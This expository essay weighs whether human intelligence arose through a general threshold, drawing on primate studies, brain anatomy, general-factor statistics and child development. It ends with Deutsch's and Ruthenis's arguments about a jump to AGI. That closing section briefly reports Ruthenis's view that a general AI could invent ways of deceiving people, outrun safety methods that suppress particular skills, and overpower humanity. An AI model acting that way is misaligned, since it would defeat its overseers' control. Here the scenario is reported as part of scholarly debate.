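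Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost bone tools and some kinds of clothing after rising seas cut them off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) disputed both this explanation and the general link between population size and tool complexity, noting that population size often fails to predict tool complexity among recent hunter-gatherers. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, though they studied only ten societies. The model also assumes that learners can identify and copy the best performer in the whole population, which is more plausible on a small island than across a continent.

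A larger or better-connected population would preserve more knowledge in every domain, so the effect would be general. But harder skills need more learners, so different skills would cross their thresholds at different times, and some would be lost again when populations shrank. This fits the patchy African record better than a single change in the brain would. On this account, an infant moved from a small population to a large one would grow up with the larger one's skills without any biological difference. This is why some writers on AI doubt that the rise of humans is a good precedent for a sudden jump in a single system.

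Population size cannot explain why an infant has to be human to learn so much from the people around it. The bonobo Kanzi also grew up among people but learned far less than children do, so some difference between individual human and ape brains must have come before any effect of population size. Children working alone also succeeded with the puzzle box, which suggests that this difference is not confined to learning from others.

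## General capacity as the human difference

Human infants may learn so much simply because their brains can handle more information. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that evolution increased information capacity throughout the human brain, and that language, complex tools and an understanding of other minds all followed from this one change. When they write that differences in degree produced differences in kind, they mean that extra capacity had threshold effects, not that humans gained a new mechanism.

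Cantlon and Piantadosi think the increase in capacity had to be general because abilities depend on one another. Noticing someone's intentions is of little use to an animal that cannot remember them or draw conclusions from them. They also use capacity to explain social learning. Someone who learns by watching has to keep up with another person's pace, so social learning should take more capacity than learning alone. That could explain why chimpanzees matched young children on physical tasks but fell far behind on social learning. This is still a conjecture, because researchers have rarely compared how fast a species learns alone and from others.

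### Partial success at human tasks

If humans only have more of what other primates have, other species should manage simple versions of supposedly human tasks and fail as they become more complicated. Several findings fit this prediction: crows match relations, Kanzi used word order, and macaques learned to nest brackets after extra training. Tool use follows a similar pattern. Chimpanzees use about 20 types of tool, but animals usually apply one object to another, as when a chimpanzee hits a nut with a stone. They rarely use one tool to make another, which requires keeping one goal in mind while working on a second.

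This evidence supports the theory only weakly, because almost any result would fit it. An animal's success can be interpreted as continuity between species, and its failure as a sign that the task required more capacity than it has. Theories that propose a missing mechanism can also allow for partial success. Penn and colleagues, for example, accept that animals reason about relations they can perceive and deny only that they reason about roles.

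### How quickly species learn and how much they remember

Cantlon and Piantadosi also predict that species will differ on basic tests of learning and memory, even when the material has no special meaning for any of them. In an oddity test, for example, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the one that differs. The table gives results that Cantlon and Piantadosi collected from this test and four others.

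| Test | Humans | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to pick the odd object 90% of the time | About 203 at ages three to five, 96 at age six | Chimpanzees 2,208, monkeys 3,508; cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 |
| Trials needed to tell sequences apart 90% of the time | 30 | Macaques 400 |
| Pictures learned | More than 2,500 in five hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years, pigeons 1,000 in 700 sessions |
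| Longest series of locations reproduced better than chance | Six | Baboons four |
| Accuracy at touching six briefly flashed numerals in order | 80% | Chimpanzees 65% |

A meta-analysis of 108 experiments on sequences, covering 14 species, also found that humans learned in far fewer trials than other animals. People reached nearly 100% accuracy in 10 trials. Pigeons reached 95% in 300 trials and then hardly improved over the next 2,000, while rats needed thousands of trials to tell two three-item sequences apart more than half the time.

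These results are hard to explain by an adaptation for language or for understanding other minds. Children learned the oddity rule with wooden blocks in fewer than a tenth of the trials that chimpanzees needed, and it is unlikely that any species evolved a faculty specifically for wooden blocks.

But the children also had advantages unrelated to inborn capacity. They knew words such as "different" and had spent years with adults who set them puzzles. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves attribute part of the human advantage to instruction. The set-up of a test matters too, since the pigeons matched monkeys after a change in training. Colombo and Scarf suggest that non-human species differ mainly in how carefully an experimenter must arrange a task for them to succeed. If so, a trial count partly measures how well the task suits the animal.

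Differences in practice have already misled researchers in the numeral test. A young chimpanzee attracted wide attention by outperforming university students, but it had practised at length and they had not. Laland and Seed report that students given equivalent training did substantially better than the chimpanzee.

The size of the human advantage also varies greatly. Chimpanzees generally performed within the human range when tested with five numerals instead of six, whereas human memory for pictures is, by one estimate, 50 times that of baboons. A single increase in capacity could affect some tests more than others, but the theory does not yet predict how large each effect should be.

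### Different methods for the same task

The remaining prediction is that a small increase in capacity can change behaviour qualitatively, as when room for a fourth item lets a learner detect the pattern ABAB. *Reversal learning* offers a possible example in living animals. An animal first learns that choosing object A earns food and choosing object B does not. The experimenter then repeatedly switches which object earns food.

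Apes and lemurs can both solve the reversal task, but by different methods. Apes learn a general rule, such as switching as soon as the food stops, so they adjust quickly to each new reversal. Lemurs and their relatives learn the first association quickly but unlearn it slowly after each reversal.

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the difference to capacity, but some animals may understand that the food has moved and still struggle to abandon a choice that used to work. The comparison also does not show how much extra capacity an animal needs to find the rule, so it cannot show that a small increase is enough.

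### A scaled-up primate brain

The most unusual feature of the human brain is its size. According to Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, its organisation and neuron density are typical of primates, and it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain that large. But it is far larger than expected for an animal of human size. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, or roughly 8 billion more. Neurons form in the cortex over about 112 days, so a human fetus has to produce almost 3 million extra neurons an hour. According to Laland and Seed, the whole human brain has three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and three times as many neurons.

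Biologists have found little in the human brain that is entirely new. The cortex has the same layers as in other apes, with similar proportions of each type of cell. Von Economo neurons, once thought to be possibly unique to humans, also exist in other primates, elephants and whales. But human neurons have longer and more branched extensions than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area examined, so the human brain differs in its connections as well as its size.

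This continuity supports a theory based on capacity, but it does not rule out a new mechanism. The computer model LISA represents roles through when ordinary neurons fire, so a brain that worked like LISA could have a new mechanism without new types of cell.

The anatomy also conflicts with one detail of the theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the rise in capacity to denser neurons, whereas Lancaster finds ordinary density but an exceptionally large number of neurons. Cantlon and Piantadosi could restate the theory in terms of number, since they also cite evidence that the number of cortical neurons predicts performance across species. But they attribute crows' cleverness to neuron density, so a theory based on number would need another explanation for it.

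The way brains grow gives the theory better support. According to Laland and Seed, a larger brain can evolve easily if the period in which it develops gets longer. The whole brain then grows together, and experience prunes the connections that the animal doesn't need. Enlarging one part at a time is harder because several parts have to change in a coordinated way. Across mammals, the sizes of different brain parts are very closely correlated, which suggests that larger brains have usually evolved in the easier way. This kind of change could improve many abilities at once, although it could also happen gradually.

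Neuroscientists disagree about whether the human brain grew evenly. Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, argues that the front of the brain expanded dramatically in humans, especially at its tip. He links this to greater working memory, more abstract thought and an ability to connect distant ideas. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply to such arguments that the front of the human brain is about as large as expected, because it takes up a larger share of the brain in primates with bigger brains. Most of the comparisons Levy reviews are with rhesus monkeys, whose brains are much smaller, so they cannot easily separate a special human expansion from the effect of size. Levy also finds the basic operations of working memory and self-control in monkeys, so his account, too, is largely one of degree, but it places the increase in one region.

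### How to calculate a general factor

Psychologists also look for general ability using a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that summarises how far people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea, and researchers usually write it as *g*.

To find a general factor, a researcher gives a group several tests and calculates the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 0 means that scores on the two tests are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of all the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. In the simplest case, there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation, *r*. The best sum then weights all the tests equally and captures this share of the variation:

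(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. Ten tests with a correlation of one third between each pair give 40%, about the usual figure for humans, while ten unrelated tests give 10%. Five unrelated tests give 20%, and five tests need an average correlation of only 0.25 to reach 40%. A percentage from a short series of animal tests is therefore weaker evidence of a general capacity than the same percentage from a long series of human tests.

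A general factor does not show why abilities are correlated. They could all depend on a shared resource such as working memory. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) also describes a *mutualism model*, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow, much as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. Scores would then become correlated without a single shared resource.

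A general factor also describes a group rather than an individual, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. If everyone in a group had identical abilities, there would be no variation and therefore no general factor, however versatile each person was.

### General factors in animals

Researchers have looked for general factors among individuals of one species and among species. The evidence within species is strongest for mice, in which a general factor typically explains 30% to 40% of the variation. Burkart and colleagues report that differences in fear, strength or swimming speed do not account for this factor. Training the mice's working memory raised their general scores, mainly by improving their attention. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports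 a similar factor. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports one across 11 tasks in cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey, but the study had only 22 animals.

The results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues re-analysed the chimpanzees' and children's scores from their earlier study, leaving out the tool-use task, and found no general factor in either species. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two groups, one for spatial tasks and one for physical and social tasks together. The children's scores fell into three, for spatial, physical and social tasks.

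The result for children is surprising, because a general factor is one of the most reliable findings in research on human intelligence. Human intelligence tests rarely include social tasks, which might explain part of the difference. The method of analysis also matters. Herrmann and colleagues sorted the tasks into domains in advance and tested whether the scores fitted. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 13 of the same tasks to 99 other chimpanzees, analysed the scores without fixing the domains beforehand, and found a general factor. It remained stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The factor seemed to disappear from the same data under a different standard calculation, which tries to separate scores into distinct clusters.

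Comparisons between species give a clearer result. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined results from nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates. A single ranking, with great apes at the top, correctly predicted 85% of the species' rankings on particular tests, and later work found that it was closely related to brain size. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) instead counted reports of 62 primate species inventing things, using tools, learning from others, deceiving others and extracting hidden food. One factor explained 65% of the variation. It correlated with Deaner's ranking, which is unlikely to be an accident because the two methods were so different.

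Studies that test individuals from several species side by side have given less support for a general factor. *A Modular Mind?*, by Federica Amici and colleagues (2012), compared individuals from seven primate species and found none. Burkart and colleagues suggest that most of these species were too similar in general ability for a general factor to stand out from chance variation and specialised skills. That is plausible, but it means that a general factor is easiest to find when researchers compare very different animals, such as lemurs and gorillas.

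### The choice of tests

A general factor can only reflect the abilities that researchers test. Many of the tests on which apes do best involve handling objects. Tool use and food extraction also favour animals with good hands. Tests of memory for thousands of hiding places might put scrub-jays at the top. Motivation and eyesight could also produce a general factor, because an animal that is hungrier or sees better may do well on every test.

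Colombo and Scarf therefore doubt that a single scale of animal intelligence is useful. They prefer to compare specific abilities that researchers can define and measure, such as learning the order of items in a list. They also point out that a difference in ability is hard to prove, because nobody can list every feature of a test that might put an animal at a disadvantage.

These objections do not explain all the evidence. Mice with higher general scores also did better on separate tests of reasoning, and the correlation with brain size would be surprising if the factor measured only dexterity or hunger. But even a real general factor may not reflect the same process in every species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a suggestion that animals rely more on learned associations and humans more on rules.

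### Why a general factor does not show a threshold

A general factor is evidence that abilities vary together, but it doesn't show whether they rose abruptly. Suppose six species score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on every test. The tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation. The same is true if the species score 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 60 on every test, although the last species is now far ahead of the rest.

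Finding a threshold would require measuring the gaps between species and dating the changes that produced them. The comparisons by Deaner and Reader also leave out humans. They suggest that general ability changed repeatedly in primate evolution, which makes a general increase in human ancestors more plausible. But a steady increase would fit these comparisons as well as a sudden one.

### Abilities that reinforce one another

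Laland and Seed agree that the human advantage spans many domains, but they attribute it to abilities that strengthen one another rather than to a single cause. They reviewed memory and planning, tool use, problem solving, social understanding and communication, and found no uniquely human trait that could explain human achievements by itself. Other animals rival or surpass people at particular skills, but no other species outperforms humans across many domains.

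Planning is one example. Scrub-jays store extra food in a room where they have learned they will get no breakfast. Apes will give up a treat now for a tool that will get them a better one later. But when a reward could drop from either of two exits, children of three or four put a hand under each, while apes did not. Planning for several possible futures is easier for someone who can consider how likely a prediction is to be wrong. Language lets people compare their predictions, so a group can consider more possibilities than any one member would.

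This feedback occurs over several timescales. Language helps a child learn to use tools, inventions such as writing change what later generations can learn, and over longer periods culture affects which genes spread. Laland and Seed think humans would have seemed less distinctive 50,000 years ago, and that the network of abilities is still changing.

Feedback between abilities could have a threshold even if no single ability does. If each point gained in language adds half a point to tool use, and vice versa, an initial gain of one point in language grows to 1.33 points. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, the initial gain grows to 5.3 points, and if each adds a full point, growth continues until something else stops it. Stronger connections between abilities could therefore have caused a large general gain. However, Laland and Seed do not estimate how strong the connections are, so their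 account does not predict whether the gain was sudden.

Laland and Seed are also more cautious about general capacity than Cantlon and Piantadosi. They find little evidence so far that humans are vastly superior to other animals at general-purpose thinking, though they consider it possible. The two pairs disagree partly about what to compare. Laland and Seed emphasise that memory works similarly across species, for example in how it resists interference. Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasise differences in amount. In one test, for example, memories faded about three times faster in monkeys than in people, and three times faster again in pigeons. Both can be right, because memory can work the same way in two species and still hold much more in one.

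### Measuring capacity separately from ability

Capacity explains human abilities only if researchers can measure it independently of those abilities. If the only evidence that children have more capacity than chimpanzees is that they learn faster, "more capacity" is another name for faster learning. Bickerton made a similar complaint about relational reinterpretation.

Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that capacity is hard to measure directly, and suggest several methods. One is to time how long people take to choose between different numbers of options. If each doubling of the options adds a fifth of a second, the person is processing about five bits of information per second. Another is to ask an animal to predict the next item in a sequence. With two equally common items, an animal that guesses at random has learned nothing, one that is always right has learned one bit per item, and one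 that is right 89% of the time has learned about half a bit. Researchers can also measure how fast an animal learns separately from how many mistakes it still makes after it stops improving, since those mistakes may come from poor motivation.

*Recoding*, or compressing information into fewer units, affects all these measures. The letters FBICIABBC are nine items to someone who does not recognise them and three to someone who knows the FBI, the CIA and the BBC. Adults recode constantly, often with words, so a test of their memory also measures what their culture has taught them. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that language increases capacity once someone has learned it. The measured difference in capacity between a human adult and an ape is therefore a poor estimate of the inborn difference.

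It is also unclear whether there is one capacity to measure. A large comparison of species used two tests of self-control, both meant to measure how well an animal resists a habitual or tempting response. Larger-brained species tended to do better, but Laland and Seed report that scores on the two tests did not correlate. Cantlon and Piantadosi allow that capacity may differ between social information and information about objects. If those differences are large, a theory of general capacity becomes a theory of several domain-specific capacities.

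A better test would measure capacity with meaningless material and use the result to predict performance on other tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi expect the number of items an animal can hold in mind to limit the rules it can learn, whether the rules concern objects or other animals. Researchers could match chimpanzees with children who remember equally long sequences, then give both groups new problems involving analogy, tools and other minds. If the theory is right, the two groups should do about equally well. If the children did much better in only one domain, they would probably have a specialised advantage there. If they did better in all of them, the memory test would have failed to measure something the domains share.

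## Stages of thinking in childhood

Children offer another way to test whether abilities rise together, because researchers can observe them as they close much of the gap between ape and adult performance. Cantlon and Piantadosi mention the view that an ape can do anything a child can do until the child is about three. If human thought depends on a general threshold that children cross after that age, their abilities in many domains should improve at about the same time. The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because children have human brains from the start and grow up among people who teach them.

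### Piaget's four stages

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking changes in all domains at once. He thought each stage of development had its own logical structure, which children applied to whatever they were thinking about. Lumen Learning's *Cognitive Development* lists his four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to age 2, infants know the world through their senses and actions. In the preoperational stage, from 2 to 7, children use words and images but don't reason logically. In the concrete operational stage, from 7 to 11, they reason logically about concrete events. In the formal operational stage that follows, they also reason logically about abstract ideas.

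Piaget's best-known evidence concerns *conservation*, the understanding that an amount stays the same when its appearance changes. An experimenter fills two identical glasses equally, then pours the contents of one into a narrower glass. Younger children usually say that the narrower glass holds more because the liquid is higher.

Children begin to conserve number, mass and volume at different ages. If conservation depended on a single logical structure, a child who acquired it should apply it to any material. Simply Psychology's *Piaget’s Theory and Stages of Cognitive Development* reports that children conserve number at about six, when they realise that spreading out a row of counters does not add any. They conserve mass later, at seven or eight according to Piaget, when they realise that a ball of clay rolled into a sausage contains as much clay as before. They conserve volume at 11 or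 12, when they expect the reshaped clay to raise the water in a glass by the same amount as before.

Barrouillet (2015) explains in *Theories of cognitive development* that these gaps helped discredit the idea of general logical structures. But the gaps alone would also fit a single ability that grows steadily, with children solving harder problems later. Barrouillet also mentions that scores on tasks from the same supposed stage correlated poorly, so children who were ahead on one task were often not ahead on another. This finding is harder to reconcile with any general cause.

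The ages also depend on how researchers ask the question. In the standard procedure, an adult asks which glass has more, pours the liquid and asks again. Repeating the question may suggest to a child that the first answer was wrong. According to Simply Psychology, much younger children succeeded when researchers asked only once and the adult no longer made the change. In 1967, Jacques Mehler and Thomas Bever showed children two rows of four clay pellets, then added two pellets to one row and squeezed it so that it was shorter than the other. The youngest children, aged about two and a half, still chose the row of six. Slightly older children often chose the longer row, but at around four, children chose correctly again. When the rows were sweets that the children could eat, children in every age group chose the six.

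### One concept at a time

Many psychologists now think children rebuild their ideas separately in each domain. Barrouillet describes an example from biology by Susan Carey and two colleagues. Young children equate being alive with being an animal that acts on purpose. Between the ages of five and 12, they replace this idea with a theory of what keeps a body alive. Some adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that leaves basic language intact, never complete this change.

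Such a change can be abrupt, as it is when children learn what number words mean. Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten without knowing what most of them mean. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Karen Wynn asked young children to give a puppet a certain number of toys. Some gave one toy when asked for one, but a handful when asked for any other number. Over the following months, children typically learn "two" and then "three". At about three and a half, they start counting out the toys and stopping at the right word, and suddenly they can give five or six as well.

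According to Carey, the child notices that each step along the list of number words corresponds to one more object. This insight gives meaning to every number the child can recite. It is a domain-specific transition, since it would not help the child understand biology.

Later work suggests that children's insight into counting is less complete than it looks. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues (2012) told children how many objects were in a box, added one, and asked how many there were now. Many children who could count out sets correctly did not know that five and one more make six. They may have learned a counting procedure first and understood why it works later. Experience also affects when children learn number words. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2014) found that children of the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, learn them in the same order as children in industrialised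 countries, but considerably later.

Children may use the same general skills to build each concept, even if they learn concepts one at a time and finish them at different ages. Carey and her colleagues attribute children's improvements across domains to *executive functions*, the skills of directing attention, holding a goal in mind and resisting habitual responses. These functions also help children construct the new theory of biology.

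### How many things a child can relate at once

The psychologist Graeme Halford proposed a more exact general limit. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, which he wrote with Wilson and Phillips, measures the difficulty of a problem by how many independently varying things have to be considered together. If someone's choice of restaurant depends only on how much money they have, the relation between money and restaurant is two-way. If the importance of the occasion changes how much they are willing to spend, the relation is three-way, and if hunger also affects the decision, it is four-way.

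Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012), in *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development*, give the median ages at which children manage each level:

| Level | Example | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | Treating an object's hiding place as something that can change | 1 year |
| Two-way | Judging that one thing is larger than another | 18 months to 2 years |
| Three-way | Working out that Bob is taller than Peter, because Bob is taller than Tom and Tom is taller than Peter | 4 to 5 years |
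| Four-way | Predicting how a balance scale tips from the weight on each side and its distance from the centre | 11 years |

The problem about Bob is three-way because neither statement alone puts the people in order. "Tom is taller than Peter" shows that Tom is either the tallest or in the middle, and only the other statement shows which.

People can reduce the number of things they have to relate at once by working on one part of a problem at a time, or by combining several quantities into one. A driver can think of speed as a single number, for example, but has to return to distance and time to work out how speed changes if the same trip takes half as long. Halford and his colleagues estimate that even adults can relate only about four things at once without such shortcuts.

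Earlier work on the balance scale had found no sign that children compared weights before about age five. Under the theory, comparing two weights is only a two-way problem, so Halford predicted that two- and three-year-olds could do it, and that they could also compare distances when the weights were equal. Halford and colleagues report that an experiment confirmed this. They also report that children became able to take both weight and distance into account at a median age of five, and that scores on three-way problems in other domains predicted this ability.

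This is some of the best evidence for a general limit in childhood, but it does not describe a general threshold. Halford and colleagues regard development as continuous. Greater capacity lets a child learn new concepts, but the child still needs experience to learn each one. Children also reach each level at different ages.

### Understanding false beliefs

The theory also offers an explanation for why young children struggle with false beliefs. A child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave, then sees another person move it to a basket. To predict that the first person will look in the box, the child has to relate what that person saw, where the toy is and where they think it is.

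Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2003) tested this explanation with three-, four- and five-year-olds in *Theory of Mind and Relational Complexity*. The children took tests of false belief and of the difference between how things look and how they are, and solved two-way and three-way problems about other material. Scores on those problems accounted for more than 80% of the *age-related variance* (the variation between children that goes with age) in the tests about minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite this result in support of their information-capacity theory.

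The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost everything about a child changes between three and five. Suppose two skills both improve with age but are otherwise unrelated, so that among children of exactly the same age, one score does not predict the other. If the first skill has a correlation of *r* with age, it will still account for *r*² of the age-related variance in the second, so a correlation of 0.9 is enough to give 81%. On typical growth figures, a child's height would account for about two-thirds of the age-related variance in false-belief scores, even though nobody thinks height affects how well children understand minds.

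A better test is whether relational ability predicts understanding of minds among children of the same age. Andrews and colleagues found that scores on the three-way problems predicted this understanding even after they adjusted for age and for scores on the two-way problems. Age alone therefore cannot explain the link, but another factor, such as vocabulary or attention, could still improve scores on both the relational problems and the tests of understanding minds.

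### Why the published ages disagree

Estimates of when children can handle four-way relations range from about three to 11 years old. Cantlon and Piantadosi's article gives Halford's estimate of 11, but also suggests that children begin to represent rules across four items between the ages of three and five.

The main reason is that researchers count differently. Cantlon and Piantadosi treat an analogy as four-way because it has four terms, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar". Halford and colleagues treat most analogies as two-way because a child can complete "mother is to baby as horse is to..." by finding the relation between mother and baby and then applying it to the horse, without considering all four terms together. They also count relational matching, such as pairing AA with BB, as two-way. By contrast, 4/8 = 3/6 is four-way because its truth depends on all four numbers. Changing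 the 6 to a 5 makes it false, even though 3 is still smaller than 5, just as 4 is smaller than 8.

A dispute over three-way relations shows that the type of test also matters. The psychologist Usha Goswami gave children two sets of three cups. The experimenter pointed to the smallest, middle or largest cup in one set, and the child had to find its counterpart in the other. In the hardest version, four-year-olds were right 86% of the time and three-year-olds 70%, which suggested that both age groups could compare three sizes at once. Halford and colleagues replied that a child who just chose the cup closest in size to the experimenter's would be right 78% of the time, more often than the three-year-olds and only a little less often than the four-year-olds. Goswami (1998), in *Is relational complexity a useful metric for cognitive development?*, accepted that relational complexity must matter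 in cognition, but argued that none of the developmental claims fitted recent research.

Halford and colleagues say they would revise the ages in their theory, rather than abandon it, if three-year-olds turned out to understand three-way relations, so an incorrect age would not refute it. A better test is its prediction that children with enough experience in each domain will master equally complex problems at about the same age. Andrews and Halford gave children aged three to eight five kinds of task, including sentence comprehension and counting. The children managed the two-way versions by three or four and the three-way versions at a median age of five.

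### Tests for a true jump

Developmental psychologists also needed a way to tell a real jump from fast but continuous improvement. Van Der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development*, took a set of tests from *catastrophe theory*, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in causes can produce sudden changes in behaviour. Their model treats conservation as a conflict between what a child sees, such as the height of the liquid, and what the child understands. The child's behaviour, *X*, settles at a value that satisfies

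*X*³ − *aX* − *b* = 0.

*X* is low when the child goes by appearances and high when the child conserves. Roughly, *a* is the strength of the conflict and *b* measures how far understanding outweighs appearance. If *a* is zero or less, *X* rises continuously as *b* rises. But if *a* is 3, *X* has two stable values, with an unstable one between them, whenever *b* is between −2 and 2. A child who starts at the lower stable value stays there until *b* reaches 2, when *X* jumps from −1 to 2. If *b* then falls, *X* stays high until *b* reaches −2, when it drops from 1 to −2.

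The model therefore predicts that scores will form two clusters with few in between, that individual children will jump from one to the other, and that the switch point will depend on the direction of change, an effect called *hysteresis*. A light switch, for example, flips at one position on the way up and another on the way down. Hysteresis is the most informative of the three predictions because rapid continuous improvement can also produce two clusters and an apparent jump.

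van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, looked for these effects in children learning to conserve. They put computers in four classrooms and tested 101 children, aged six to ten, 11 times over seven months. Some problems were like Piaget's. In others, the amounts differed but pouring brought the liquid to the same height, so a child who always answered "equal" would be wrong.

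The response patterns formed the expected clusters, with about 80% following one of two strategies, either judging consistently by height or conserving on both types of problem. Thirty-one children used both strategies, and 24 of them switched sharply between one session and the next, within about three weeks. One child switched during a mid-session pause of about 30 seconds. The other 70 children showed no significant improvement.

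When van der Maas and Molenaar aligned the records of the 24 children at the point where each child's score jumped, a step fitted the scores much better than a steady rise. But they had chosen these children because their scores rose sharply, so a step was bound to fit well. They also accept that very fast continuous growth could look the same with sessions so far apart.

Just before they began to conserve, seven children answered "equal" to every problem, as if they had discovered that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and then applied the answer too widely. This intermediate strategy suggests that a new idea can take shape in steps even when the scores jump.

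To test for hysteresis, the researchers asked 65 children whether a ball of clay weighed the same as another piece, which they rolled into a sausage 10, 20, 40 and then 80 centimetres long before shortening it again. One child thought the weights were equal until the sausage reached 80 centimetres, then said that the ball was heavier. As the sausage was shortened, the child gave the same answer at 40 centimetres and returned to "equal" only at 20. But 43 children were right every time, and only 11 response patterns showed either hysteresis or a single switch. In a computer version with liquid, four of 80 children showed hysteresis. van der Maas and Molenaar call the clay results inconclusive, so the most informative prediction remains largely untested.

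Even a proven jump in conservation would be domain-specific unless other abilities jumped with it. A child who suddenly conserves liquid at seven may take another four years to conserve volume. To establish a general threshold, researchers would have to test the same children often on several unrelated tasks and show that each child's jumps came closer together than expected from the typical ages for those tasks.

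## The claim that general intelligence is all or nothing

Some writers on AI argue on theoretical grounds for a general threshold, though studies of children have not established a jump that crosses domains. These writers hold that a mind either can model anything or can't, much as a computer either can run any program or can't. If so, a mind that acquires general intelligence gains access to every domain at once.

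### Two rules that differ in one case

A computing system is *universal* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A small difference can decide whether a system has this property. For example, a long row of cells, each on (1) or off (0), can all update together under either of two rules. Under the first, a cell will be on at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now. The second rule is the same, except that a cell turns off if it and both its neighbours are on. The table shows what each rule does to a row that starts with one cell on.

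| Step | Without the exception | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 1111 | 1101 |
| 4 | 11111 | 11111 |
| 5 | 111111 | 110001 |

Without the exception, the 1s spread to the left and never turn off, whatever the starting row, so the system isn't universal. With the exception, patterns form that move, collide and change one another. Mathematicians call this version Rule 110, and in 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that it is universal, meaning it can run any program if given the right starting row.

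Universality is also a ceiling. Any universal system can imitate any other, so none of them can compute something that the rest can't.

### Deutsch's argument that nothing lies above us

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks this ceiling applies to minds. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, concludes that people can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can. His argument, which he has filled in elsewhere, has four premises:

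1. Thinking is a form of computation. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch says that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. A universal computer could therefore simulate a brain like any other physical object.
2. Human brains are universal. People can work through the steps of a universal computer in their heads, and no known model of computation is more powerful.
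3. Brains therefore differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and technology can make up the difference.
4. People can understand anything that has an explanation.

The last premise is Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the reply from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the obstacle is a lack of speed or memory, he says, computers can remove it, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is anything else, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers little better than appealing to the supernatural.

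Deutsch thinks intelligence takes more than universal hardware. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, he says the brain, a chess engine and a language model are equally universal as hardware. He thinks a mind is a particular kind of program that nobody yet understands. He expects AGI to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful.

### Ruthenis's argument that AI will change sharply

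Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, also starts from universality, but draws a much more alarming conclusion:

1. Some abilities are all or nothing, as universality in computing shows.
2. Human understanding is universal in the same way. People can think about any mathematical object, and they cope with complicated ones by grouping the parts into something new, as when they treat thousands of traders as a market.
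3. Any agent that has to deal with the whole world needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.
4. A distinct mechanism produces the ability. It can use a new concept to make plans without first practising with it.

Ruthenis concludes that AI will change sharply once training assembles this mechanism. To explain what the mechanism does, he imagines someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing an opponent that moves at random. The person would soon see that the centre square is valuable, without playing thousands of practice games.

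Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 instead only put new names into patterns they already had. For example, a model that reads that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out 3 + vulpnftj, even though it has probably never seen the word. He thought that enough patterns of this kind, at many levels of abstraction, could pass for general intelligence.

Ruthenis thinks the mechanism can't be confined to one domain, so it would produce a general threshold in the strict sense. An AI able to invent a new field of mathematics would also be able to invent ways of deceiving people. Methods that keep earlier AI safe by finding and suppressing particular skills would stop working, since the new system could create replacements for those skills.

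### The same premise and opposite forecasts

Deutsch and Ruthenis both think that general intelligence is all or nothing, that humans already have it, that AI will acquire it in a jump, and that no higher kind of mind exists. Deutsch infers that an AGI would be a person like any other, dangerous in the ways that people are, whereas Ruthenis thinks it could soon overpower humanity even if it were only slightly more capable than people.

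Ruthenis and Deutsch disagree about speed and memory. Ruthenis expects the first AGI to have far more computing power than it needs, because developers will already have built enormous systems without the mechanism for general intelligence. Deutsch answers this kind of worry by arguing that people can use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking.

But a faster computer speeds up only the work a person gives it. Suppose a scientist spends half her time thinking and half waiting for calculations. A computer ten times as fast makes her about 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast one could only double her speed. An AI that did all its thinking on the computer would become ten times as fast. To match that, Deutsch would need some way to speed up the brain itself, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022), doubted that this would be easy. Although both men begin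 with a difference in kind, the choice between the two forecasts therefore depends on how much faster an AI could think than a person with a computer.

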